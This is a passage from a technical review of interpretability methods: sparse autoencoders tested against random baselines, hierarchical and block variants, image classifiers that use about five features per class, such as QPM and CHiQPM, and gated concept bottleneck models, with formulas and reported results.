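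Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the units' token entropy. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later units responded to a wider range of tokens. In random models it tended to stay low. The team concludes that high average scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but not that SAEs learn nothing from them. It recommends routinely comparing against random networks and calls for measures of how abstract a unit is.

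The scores may even be biased towards simple units. Among the first five units listed by Cunningham and colleagues, those for the letter W and the number 5 scored 0.55 and 0.57, while one for legal terms scored 0.19 and one for actions scored −0.11. Five examples are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if surface features are easier to describe.

### Random dictionaries and the replies

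A related test randomises part of the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how well the single best unit detects a concept such as positive sentiment. With about 225 units active at a time, a fully trained SAE reached 0.70 accuracy. An SAE with a random, frozen decoder also reached 0.70, and one with a random, frozen encoder reached 0.65.

The random decoder's success is less surprising, because the encoder could still learn what each unit should respond to. A random encoder's units have not been trained to respond to anything in particular. Much of their success probably comes from the test picking the best of many units for each concept. If embeddings varied equally along 50 directions, the best of 16,000 random units would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with any given direction.

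SAEs with random decoders also did well on RAVEL, which tests whether editing a model's activations can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. Good editing results therefore don't show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

The most direct replies accept these results and propose further checks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that SAEs trained on a random version of the language model GPT-2 can get high automated scores. However, their units don't reappear when training starts from a different random seed, so the paper recommends testing for reappearance as well. This test is useful, but a unit can pass it and still detect only a single word.

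*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) introduces a measure of abstractness, the nonlocality score, that requires no labels and no language model as a judge. The score ranks a unit that depends on context above one that depends on a particular token in 73–84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also applied the score to units that help block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the effective units tracked position in the text rather than harmful intent. In one reasoning model, steering units with high scores raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.6 points, a larger gain than from steering units with low scores, but the gains varied between models.

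### Testing SAEs on image encoders

The same questions apply to image encoders, where the usual measures give conflicting results. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested all 27 combinations of three kinds of SAE, three encoders and three photograph collections. To adapt automated scoring to images, they divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption every patch. A language model then read the captions and activations for five pictures, guessed the unit's concept, and predicted the unit's activation in the patches of ten other pictures. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

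| SAE | Units active | Description score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| Top-K | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

These are averages over the nine combinations for each SAE. Matching pursuit chooses units one at a time, taking whichever best accounts for the part of the embedding not yet explained. Every SAE reconstructed its embeddings well, explaining 89–99% of the variance, yet no combination had a description score above 0.44. The SAEs also ranked differently on the two interpretability scores, with matching pursuit first by description and last by monosemanticity.

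Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that a vision SAE is interpretable. The disagreement between the measures supports this, but the low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because two of the three kinds of SAE had a fifth or half of their units active, far more than in most studies of sparse codes. The third, which was truly sparse, had the best description scores.

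The captions are also a problem, because the team instructed the captioning model to describe only the textures, shapes and colours in each patch. A unit for a harbour scene would be unlikely to score well, since no single patch shows a harbour. The team acknowledges that captions lose information and that a low score may not reflect a flaw in the unit.

A survey of 16 people provided a partial check of the automated method. The method's scores for 14 pictures had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The survey covered only two units, one for branches and one for water.

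### Surface features and abstract ones

Some SAE units represent abstract concepts, but many are surprisingly narrow. In one large dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred units that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Larger dictionaries made units more specific. The SAE with 512 units had one for base64 strings, while the SAE with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The third is more abstract because the property it tracks is invisible until someone decodes the string.

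The choice of input also affects how abstract the units can be. ClassifSAE reads a single summary position per text instead of every token, so its units have to reflect differences between whole texts, though they could still just detect topic words. In the pathology classifier, some units matched glandular structures, which are object parts rather than textures, while others matched blur.

Sparsity can work against general concepts. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0), the features specific to corgis have the direction (0, 1), and a picture of a corgi has the embedding (1, 1). An SAE can represent the picture with a dog unit and a corgi unit, each with an activation of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. It can also use a single corgi unit with the unit-length direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of about 1.41, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favors the second solution, in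 which the dog unit doesn't activate for corgis. Researchers call this absorption. The dog unit then represents "dog, except for the breeds that have their own units".

### Hierarchical autoencoders

One remedy is to build the relation between general and specific concepts into the SAE. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gave each unit of an ordinary Top-K SAE a small SAE of its own. The reconstruction is

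$$\hat h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left(z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(P_j h)\right),$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of the general unit. $P_j$ projects the embedding into a space of four or eight dimensions, the small SAE activates one of its 16 or 64 units there, and $U_j$ projects the result back. A corgi becomes "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The corgi unit can't replace the dog unit, because it can only be active when the dog unit is.

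The team trained the design on a billion hidden states that Gemma 2-2B, a small Google language model, produced while processing Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the states better than an ordinary SAE and showed less absorption on a test of whether one unit can detect a word's first letter. Translations of the same sentence also shared more of their eight most active units, an average of 4.1 across six language pairs, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary SAE.

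Grandien and colleagues' measure of hierarchy can't show whether this hierarchy is meaningful, because the design guarantees a perfect score. A unit for marriage has more specific units for divorce and engagement, and it also responds to the Hindi word *shaadi*. But text about Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs, activates a general unit for words that sound like "pay". The design can therefore group units by sound or spelling as well as by meaning. The team also reports that some units remain hard to interpret.

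This kind of hierarchy also covers only part of what people mean by a higher-order concept. It connects dogs with corgis, but it doesn't show which simpler features make up a hoof or a harbour scene.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts may not fit into a single unit. An SAE gives every concept one direction and one strength, which suits a property that varies only in strength. But a curve also has an orientation, and orientations form a circle. A single number can't represent that circle without a break, so an SAE uses a separate unit for each range of angles. Ivanov and colleagues' example of the days of the week is similar.

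Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single units with blocks. Each block has several coordinates, and the sparse layer keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length:

$$\hat h = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ blocks with the largest } \|z_g\|_2 .$$

The length shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety it is. In tests on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres, individual blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for single units of an ordinary SAE.

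Blocks also give a shorter description of real activations. Recording which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three coordinates and these are treated as separate units, recording which 30 of the 3,000 are active takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks need more numbers to describe the position inside them, so increasing block size shortens the description only up to a point. For DINOv3, an image encoder Meta trained without labels, the total description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block.

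The team also measured how many dimensions the blocks used. The stable rank of a block is the sum of its squared activations across all directions divided by the sum along its strongest direction. A block that varies equally in three directions has a stable rank of 3, and one with sums of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 along three directions has a stable rank of 1.2. The average levelled off at about 3, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. This is an average for one encoder, so some concepts may need only one direction.

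Curves provided a test with a partly known answer. Earlier research had found units in the image classifier Inception v1 that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, and SAEs had divided the orientations even more finely. A single block covered all of them. In DINOv3, another block tracked the brightness of the lighting across twelve computer-generated objects as a virtual sun moved around them. This block is more general than a texture detector because its response persists when the object changes, but brightness is still a simple concept.

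Blocks would make an explanation shorter but harder to use with a linear classifier. Suppose a block represents curves as points on a circle around zero, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its contribution to a class is

$$w_1\cos\theta + w_2\sin\theta,$$

which is positive for half the orientations and negative for the other half. The classifier can favour curves that point one way, but it can't favour curves in general unless it also receives the block's length as an input.

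## Image classifiers that use about five features per class

An explanation can also be short because each class depends on only a few features, however many features are active. This is weight sparsity, and it needs no separate sparse layer. The classifier computes $y = Vh$ directly from the embedding $h$, where each coordinate of $h$ is a feature and almost all entries of $V$ are zero. The designs below remove connections only in the last layer, whereas Gao and colleagues removed them throughout a language model. Most of these designs then retrain the extractor so that its features suit the few remaining connections.

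### A sparse classifier on unchanged features

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) kept a trained network's feature extractor and refitted only the last layer, using the elastic-net penalty that *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* later adopted. This penalty has an L1 term, which drives weights to zero, and a squared term, half the sum of the squared weights, which spreads weight across features that carry the same information. If the weights of two identical features must add up to 1, the L1 term is 1 however the weight is divided, but the squared term is 0.5 if one feature has all the weight and 0.25 if it is split evenly.

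The team fitted the layer with a series of penalty strengths, starting with one so large that every weight was zero. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) fell from 74.0% with all 2,048 features to 72.2% with 20 to 30 per class.

Listing the heaviest features of a dense layer, instead of using a sparse one, can mislead. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten heaviest features per class, the dense classifier's accuracy fell to 58.5%, but it still reached 55.2% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. The sparse classifier's accuracy was 69.8% with only its ten heaviest features and 10.8% without them, so those features accounted for most of its decisions.

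Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also tried to predict the network's choices. They saw images representing five features that the classifier used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight, and picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The gap remained when the correct photograph showed some other class (57.3% against 30.6%), so the workers weren't just recognising the object.

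This is good evidence that sparse links make decisions easier to follow, but it doesn't show that they make features more meaningful, because both classifiers used the same features. Five random features also cover much more of a decision based on about 39 features, as the sparse classifier's decisions were in this test, than of one that can use 2,048. The network was adversarially trained, meaning that its training images included small distortions designed to fool it. Images representing such a network's features are easier to read, but the sparse version was only 57.7% accurate.

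Some features did have effects that matched people's descriptions. In a separate study, workers described what the images that most strongly activated a feature had in common, and the team then edited those patterns into other photographs. Adding water changed the network's prediction to "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence changed it to "ballplayer". Both patterns belong to the background, and the method was designed mainly to expose faults of this kind.

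### Fifty features, retrained to fit

*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) then reduced both the number of links and the number of features, to an average of five features per class and only 50 features in total. It bases the limit of five on George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

Their SLDD-Model (Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision) starts from an ordinary dense network. A variant of Wong and colleagues' solver adds one feature at a time until it has 50, then fits sparse weights from those features to the classes. Finally, the team freezes the weights and retrains the extractor so that the features adapt to them.

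Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost by making the links sparse. On ImageNet, the dense ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, and the unretrained sparse layer scored 58.0% with at most five features per class. The retrained SLDD-Model reached 76.7% with five per class when it could choose from all 2,048 features, and 72.8% when it had only 50. Limiting each class to five features therefore did not reduce accuracy after retraining, but shrinking the shared pool to 50 lowered it by about four points.

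The team also changed the first stage of training. The extractor produces a map for each feature, a coarse grid showing where in the image the feature is active, and the feature's value $h_d$ is the average of its map. With only five features per class, two that respond to the same thing waste one of the five places. The feature diversity loss therefore rewards maps that peak in different cells:

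$$\hat s^{\,d}_{ij} = \text{softmax}(m^d)_{ij}\cdot\frac{h_d}{\max h}\cdot\frac{|v_{\hat c d}|}{\|v_{\hat c}\|_2}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_d \hat s^{\,d}_{ij} .$$

Here $m^d$ is the map of feature $d$, and $\hat c$ is the predicted class. The two fractions give more influence to features that are strongly active and matter for that class.

This example uses a grid of four cells and two equally important features, and leaves out the fractions. If both maps are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the largest values in the four cells add up to 1.0, so the loss is −1.0. If the second map peaks in a different cell, the largest values are 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss falls to −1.6. On CUB-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, this loss raised the accuracy of the 50-feature model from 83.4% to 84.0%.

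The loss only encourages features to respond to different parts of an image. It therefore discourages a colour feature and a texture feature from both responding to the same wing, even though they are different concepts. It also doesn't stop a single feature from responding to eyes in one species and tails in another.

### Yes-or-no links

The SLDD-Model's links still have weights of different sizes, and some are negative. The group's next design, Q-SENN (2024), restricts the weights to +1, 0 and −1, up to a common scale. It also alternates between choosing links and retraining, whereas the SLDD-Model does each once. But classes can still have different numbers of features and different constant terms, which makes them hard to compare.

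Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) removed these differences in *QPM*. In their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, every class has exactly five features, each link is either present or absent, and there is no constant term, so a class's score is the sum of its five features.

They choose the features and the links together, by solving one optimisation problem. Let $s_d$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $d$, and $v_{cd}$ be 1 if it links feature $d$ to class $c$. The problem is to maximise

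$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,v_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

subject to

$$\sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d v_{cd}\,s_d = 5, \qquad \sum_d v_{cd}\,v_{c'd}\,s_d < 5 \quad (c \ne c').$$

The first sum rewards linking a class to features that tend to be active for it, where $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the feature's value and membership of the class. The second penalises keeping two features that correlate with the same classes. The third favours features that are active in a small part of the image. The constraints set the number of features, give every class five of them, and prevent two classes from having the same five.

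The problem is quadratic because it multiplies pairs of yes-or-no variables. With 200 bird species and 2,048 features, there are 409,600 possible links. The team makes this manageable by first requiring five features per class only on average, then adding constraints for the classes that break the rules. An optimiser usually finds the solution in under four hours for the birds and about eleven hours for ImageNet. A run of about three days improved the objective by 0.5% but lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, which is unsurprising because the objective only estimates how useful the features will be after retraining.

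Retraining keeps the links fixed but changes the features, which still resemble the originals. In QPM, the correlation between a feature's values before and after retraining averages 0.855.

### Telling two cowbirds apart

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), the successor to QPM, provides the clearest example of how to read such a classifier. It describes a version that uses three of 30 features for each species. Three of its species have these features, and the activations are invented for illustration.

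| Species | Features | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed Cowbird | 7, 8, 17 | 1.5 + 3 + 2 | 6.5 |
| Shiny Cowbird | 1, 8, 17 | 0.2 + 3 + 2 | 5.2 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | 4, 8, 17 | 0 + 3 + 2 | 5.0 |

Features 8 and 17 are common to all three black birds. Feature 7 responds to the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye, and feature 4 to the blackbird's red wing. Because every link has the same weight, the shared features cancel when we compare the two cowbirds:

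$$y_{\text{bronzed}} - y_{\text{shiny}} = (h_7 + h_8 + h_{17}) - (h_1 + h_8 + h_{17}) = h_7 - h_1 .$$

The choice between them depends only on whether feature 7 is stronger than feature 1. If a leaf hid the eye and $h_7$ fell to zero, the model would choose Shiny Cowbird, with a score of 5.2 against 5.0. The QPM paper shows errors of this kind in a model with five features per species.

Two classes are easiest to compare when they share all their features but one. In QPM with five features per class, only 26 of the 19,900 pairs of bird species meet this condition. CHiQPM raises the number to 120 by adding a constraint. It finds the pairs of classes whose features are most alike in the dense network and makes many of these pairs differ in only one feature.

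CHiQPM also gives a hierarchical explanation for each photograph. It ranks the predicted class's features from strongest to weakest, then finds the classes that share the top one, the top two, and so on. In one photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the eye is pale and hard to see, and feature 7 barely activates. Features 8 and 17 are clearly active, so the model predicts a set of black birds instead of a single species.

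The size of the set is determined by a method called conformal prediction, which uses labelled photographs held back from training to choose a cut-off, so that the set contains the right answer with a chosen average frequency. With five features per species, CHiQPM's sets contain 1.7 species on average when they include the right one 90% of the time, and 9.1 when they include it 95% of the time. These sets are easier to explain than those from a standard method that ignores the hierarchy, but the standard method's sets are smaller, averaging 1.3 species at 90% and 2.4 at 95%.

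### Why sharing discourages class detectors

Sparse links alone can produce features that merely copy the label. In an extreme case, the QPM team found that a sparse layer on a newer set of ResNet-50 weights reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class. The team built QPM on an older set of weights whose features were less tied to single classes, so part of the generality of QPM's features comes from those weights.

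A small pool makes single-species features impractical. With 200 species and five features each, there are 1,000 links between features and species. A model with 1,000 features could link each one to a single species, but with 50 features, each is linked to 20 species on average. If one of them responded only to Bronzed Cowbirds, it wouldn't help identify the other 19 species, and training would tend to correct this. A small pool can still distinguish all 200 species, because there are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50.

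PIP-Net, a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned examples, also has sparse links but lacks this limit. It uses 731 features for the 200 species, and some of those features have 99% of their activity in one class.

The number of features per class also matters, because a class's only feature must identify the class alone and so tends to copy the label. In a version of QPM that required an average of five features per class rather than exactly five, classes with fewer features had less general ones, and accuracy on the birds fell from 85.1% to 84.3%.

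However, a feature shared between classes doesn't have to represent one concept. It could respond to the eye in some of its 20 species, the tail in others and the background in the rest. Training labels don't distinguish this mixture from a single shared property if both are active for the right species.

The pressure to copy labels can also return when only one feature separates two similar classes. Suppose the network gives a Bronzed Cowbird a probability of 0.6, the Shiny Cowbird 0.3999 and all other classes together 0.0001. Cross-entropy pushes up feature 7, which only the correct species has, with a strength of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. It pushes up features 8 and 17 with a strength of $1 - 0.9999 = 0.0001$, because they raise both cowbirds' scores. The push on feature 7 is 4,000 times stronger, so training rewards it for responding to anything typical of Bronzed Cowbirds, not just the eye. A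 toy example in the CHiQPM paper has about the same ratio.

CHiQPM counters this with a feature grounding loss,

$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{\bar h_{\text{linked}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}}{\max h},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{linked}}$ is the average activation of the correct class's features and $\bar h_{\text{other}}$ that of all the rest. It rewards all the linked features equally, including the shared ones. CHiQPM also sets negative activations to zero, so this design has some activation sparsity as well. On the bird photographs, about 22% of its features are active at a time.

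### Accuracy and the other scores

The group's later papers compare all the designs on the same ResNet-50. The last three columns give results for the bird images, which the team cropped to the bird. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Diversity | Generality | Match with similar species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 57.7 | 98.0 | 34.0 |
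| Sparse layer, not retrained | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 97.8 | 2.5 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 90.1 | 97.0 | 47.9 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 75.0 |

The loss in accuracy is small, at most 1.3 points for CHiQPM. Allowing ten features per class instead of five raised QPM's accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

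The other scores need more caution. Diversity measures whether a class's five features are active in different places, and it would be 20% if all five feature maps coincided. The retrained models score well, but the diversity loss trains them for nearly the same property.

Generality is 100% minus the share of a feature's activity that falls in its top class. Bricken and colleagues counted selectivity for a few classes as a success in their memory layer, whereas here a wide spread across classes counts as a success. But a feature that fires equally for 20 species and never for the others scores only $1 - \tfrac{1}{20} = 95\%$. The dense network's features score higher because they respond a little to almost everything. A low score therefore suggests a class detector, while a very high one may just mean that the feature isn't selective. PIP-Net's 75.6% is low enough to be a concern, but the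 differences among the models in the table aren't very informative.

For the last column, people marked 312 attributes in the bird photographs, such as eye colour. The score measures whether the 25 pairs of species most alike in these attributes also share features in the model. CHiQPM's jump to 75% is partly due to its design, which makes similar classes share features. It does this without using the annotations, so the result still shows that the species it gives shared features tend to be ones that people's annotations also mark as similar. It doesn't show that any particular feature has a meaning, because two species can share four features that nobody can name.

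TravelingBirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, gives more practical evidence. Each species appears against one kind of scenery during training and against random scenery in the test. The dense network scored 33.8%, the sparse layer without retraining 35.6% and QPM 64.7%. Changing the term $b_d$ to favour features active near the centre of the image raised QPM's score to 68.9%. Sparse links alone added only 1.8 percentage points, so most of the gain must come from the rest of the procedure.

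### Freezing the extractor

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) keeps the feature extractor frozen, unlike the group's previous designs, which all retrain the whole extractor. The extractor is DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels that produces an embedding for each patch of an image. A small trainable network converts each embedding into 512 new features, and averaging these over the patches gives the values that the classifier uses. The QPM procedure then selects 50 features and links five to each class.

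Even when the extractor is frozen, the small network can still adapt the features to the links, but it needs some depth to do so. Adding layers made no measurable difference to a dense classifier but greatly improved the sparse one. Training is also faster, at 6 seconds per pass through the data compared with 40 for QPM on a ResNet-50.

On uncropped bird photographs, DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy, an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole image reached 87.9%, and QPM on a ResNet-50 reached 82.9%. On cars, DINO-QPM reached 94.0%, the linear classifier 91.7% and QPM 92.1%. Accuracy was the same with 40 features and four per class as with 50 features and five per class.

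The result depends heavily on the frozen encoder. With the original DINO, an earlier version of the encoder, accuracy on the bird images was only 37.1%.

### Do the features mean what their images suggest?

These papers explain a feature mainly by colouring the part of the photograph where it is active. For one feature of the Bronzed Cowbird, the colour falls on the eye, which suggests the name "red eye". The QPM team tested that name using the annotations. Among photographs of species that share at least four of their five features with the Bronzed Cowbird, the feature's activation was higher when annotators had marked a red eye, by nearly four times its average activation. The difference shrank as the team included less similar species, because the feature also responds to other things in those birds.

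Norrenbrock and colleagues describe such features as locally monosemantic and globally polysemantic, and call their evidence anecdotal. If they are right, "red eye" is a fair name for the feature when the choice is between two cowbirds, but it is misleading across the whole dataset. Even the local result is ambiguous, because among such similar species, having a red eye may be almost equivalent to being a Bronzed Cowbird, so a feature that detected the species could also pass the test. The feature does not activate in photographs where the eye is hidden, which is evidence against this explanation, but the team chose those photographs as illustrations, so they may not be representative.

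The other evidence on meaning is a score called feature alignment. For each feature, it finds the annotated attribute whose presence makes the most difference to the feature's activation, then divides that difference by the feature's average activation. CHiQPM scores 3.8 on the birds and QPM 1.9. Norrenbrock and colleagues take this as a sign that CHiQPM's features are closer to human concepts, which is probably partly right. But the score also rises when features are active less often. A feature that is active, at constant strength, in exactly the photographs that show an attribute scores 10 if 10% of photographs show it, but only 2 if half do. The grounding loss raised alignment from 3.0 to 3.8 and also reduced the share of active features from 40% to 22%.

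The coloured maps are only limited evidence of what the features represent. Zimmermann and colleagues measure plausibility, the share of the maps' activity that falls within or just outside the bird's outline. DINO-QPM scores 95.0%, while a dense classifier on the same frozen patches scores 32.7%. This shows that the features respond to the bird rather than the branches, but not which part of the bird they represent. In another version, the classifier used only DINOv2's summary of the whole image. The team produced maps for this version by applying the same small network to the patches. These maps scored 99.2% even though they played no part in the decision, and the team considers that score less meaningful.

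DINOv2 also mixes information between patches before the small network processes them. A patch on the beak can therefore carry information about the rest of the bird, so a map may show where the encoder stores evidence rather than where that evidence appears in the photograph. The method seems to benefit from this mixing. A larger DINOv2 encoder gave lower accuracy, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that this was because its patches contained too little information about the whole image.

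The problem is more obvious on ImageNet, where each of the 50 features serves about 100 classes, leaving more room for mixed meanings. The CHiQPM paper also reports a feature whose map consistently shows much of its activity in the same patch of the image, so the map can't be a reliable guide to what the feature detects.

A reader could have predicted some errors from the explanations. QPM separates Rottweilers from Dobermans only by features of the head, and it confuses the two breeds in photographs where the head is hidden or at an awkward angle. These are again selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often such predictions would be right.

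Human tests could settle much of this, but the papers on QPM, CHiQPM and DINO-QPM report none. The CHiQPM paper describes human studies of its explanations as valuable future work that was out of scope. Such studies are needed because people often couldn't predict which image parts earlier classifiers based on learned examples would treat as similar, according to research that Norrenbrock and colleagues cite. Wong and colleagues' guessing task would suit these models well. People could see a class's five features and predict the model's choice on new photographs, including some with the eye or the head covered.

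## Gates that pick a few named concepts for each input

Norrenbrock and colleagues had to work out what their features meant after training, whereas in a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the designers choose and name the concepts beforehand. The model scores the picture for each concept, such as "striped chest", and a linear classifier uses only those scores to classify it. A user who notices that the model has missed a striped chest can correct that score and get a new answer.

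The original design needs training pictures that people have labelled with every concept, which is expensive. Many newer models instead take the scores from an image-text model such as CLIP. CLIP turns the picture and a phrase such as "striped chest" into vectors in the same space, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. Designers can then use any list of phrases without labelling anything.

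But these concept lists can run to thousands of phrases, and every phrase has some similarity to every picture. Sparse links from concepts to classes still left 4,238 of 4,521 concepts in use for an average ImageNet picture in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, while a gate that depended on the picture cut a list of 3,000 unnamed concepts to 21.

### How the class label trains the gate

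Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, gave each named concept a switch. If $h$ is CLIP's embedding of the picture and $t_m$ its embedding of concept $m$'s name, the model computes

$$s_m = \cos(h, t_m), \qquad \pi_m = \sigma(w_m \cdot h), \qquad z_m = g_m s_m, \qquad y = Vz .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The switch $g_m$, called a Bernoulli gate, is 1 with probability $\pi_m$ and 0 otherwise. CLIP stays frozen, and training adjusts only the gate weights $w_m$ and the classifier $V$.

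The loss adds a penalty for switching concepts on:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_m \left[\pi_m \ln\frac{\pi_m}{\alpha} + (1-\pi_m)\ln\frac{1-\pi_m}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the gate's probability is from a target $\alpha$. (The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty, but minimising the loss requires a plus.) The team set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0001. A concept whose gate probability is 1 therefore adds $0.0001 \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 0.0009$ to the loss, so switching on a concept lowers the total loss if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than that.

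As with JumpReLU, training replaces the hard switch with a substitute, here a smooth one. In its standard form, with $a_m = w_m \cdot h$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$g_m = \sigma\left(\frac{a_m + \ln u - \ln(1-u)}{0.1}\right).$$

Dividing by 0.1 pushes most values close to 0 or 1. If $a_m = 1$, for example, the gate is mostly on when $u$ is above 0.27, which happens with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

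No part of this loss compares the chosen concepts with what the picture shows. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives the strength with which training pushes switch $m$ towards on:

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{ce}}}{\partial g_m} = s_m\left(V_{ym} - \sum_c p_c V_{cm}\right),$$

where $y$ here is the correct class and $p_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$. Suppose "red bill" has a CLIP score of 0.2, a weight of 2 to the correct species and an average weight of 0.5 over the species the model is considering. The push is $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$. If a leaf hides the bill but CLIP still gives 0.2, the push is the same.

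CLIP often gives such scores. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports failure rates of 40–50% in a test of whether CLIP scores pictures with a concept above pictures without it.

With the larger of two CLIP encoders, the 2023 gate gave these results:

| Dataset | Concepts available | Average number on | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
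| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2 | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 28 | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 211 | 28 | 75.1% | 79.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 176 | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 314 | 77.9% | 79.3% |

Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets even though the classifier received far fewer scores. Removing distracting concepts may explain some of the gain. But the gate also applies its own weights to the whole embedding, so it can pass on information about the class that the concept scores don't contain.

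### Why binary accuracy hides wrong concepts

The 2023 paper illustrated the chosen concepts with examples but didn't check them against annotations. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, a follow-up by the same team, checked them using the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts both chosen and present divided by the number chosen or present. The gate scored 9.5% on the bird photographs and 15.7% on SUN, a collection of scenes.

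Many papers instead report binary accuracy, the share of all concepts that the model correctly marks as present or absent. Suppose 10 of 100 listed concepts are present, and the gate switches on five, of which two are correct. It has made 11 mistakes, three wrong choices and eight omissions, so its binary accuracy is 89% even though most of its explanation is false. A gate that switched on nothing would score higher, at 90%.

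Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore measure two other things for each picture. If $g_m$ is 1 for a concept that is on and $r_m$ is 1 for a concept that annotators marked as present, then for $M$ concepts

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m g_m, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_m g_m r_m}{\sum_m g_m} .$$

In the example, sparsity is 95% and precision is 2/5, or 40%. A picture with no active concepts gets a precision of zero, so a model can't raise its average precision by leaving difficult pictures unexplained. The eight omissions don't lower precision, because a short explanation doesn't have to list everything in the picture.

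Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity $S$, precision $P$ and classification accuracy $A$, each averaged over the dataset:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac1S + \frac1P + \frac1A} .$$

If the model in the example classifies 80% of pictures correctly, its Clarity is 0.62, while the ordinary average of the three numbers is 0.72. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest number, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

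### What the gates switched on

Panousis and Marcos compared concept scores from CLIP's similarity with those from a linear detector trained on annotations, using the 312 annotated attributes of CUB and the 102 of SUN. CLIP detected bird attributes poorly. With its larger encoder, it scored a present attribute above an absent one with probability 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5. The trained detector reached 0.859.

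Each source fed three kinds of gate, all computed from $a_m = w_m \cdot h$. The L1 gate is simply $g_m = \sigma(a_m)$, with a penalty on the sum of the gate values. The L0 gate aims to penalise the number of active concepts. It draws a noisy value $q$ by the same formula as the smooth Bernoulli gate, then stretches and clips it:

$$g_m = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2q - 0.1)) .$$

Any $q$ below 0.083 becomes exactly 0, and any above 0.917 becomes exactly 1. The penalty is the probability that the gate isn't zero, which has a usable slope. The third gate is the Bernoulli gate from 2023. The researchers trained each gate on the class labels, froze it, tried a range of cut-offs for counting a concept as on, and retrained the classifier for each cut-off. The results below use the larger CLIP encoder, the bird photographs and the cut-off with the highest Clarity.

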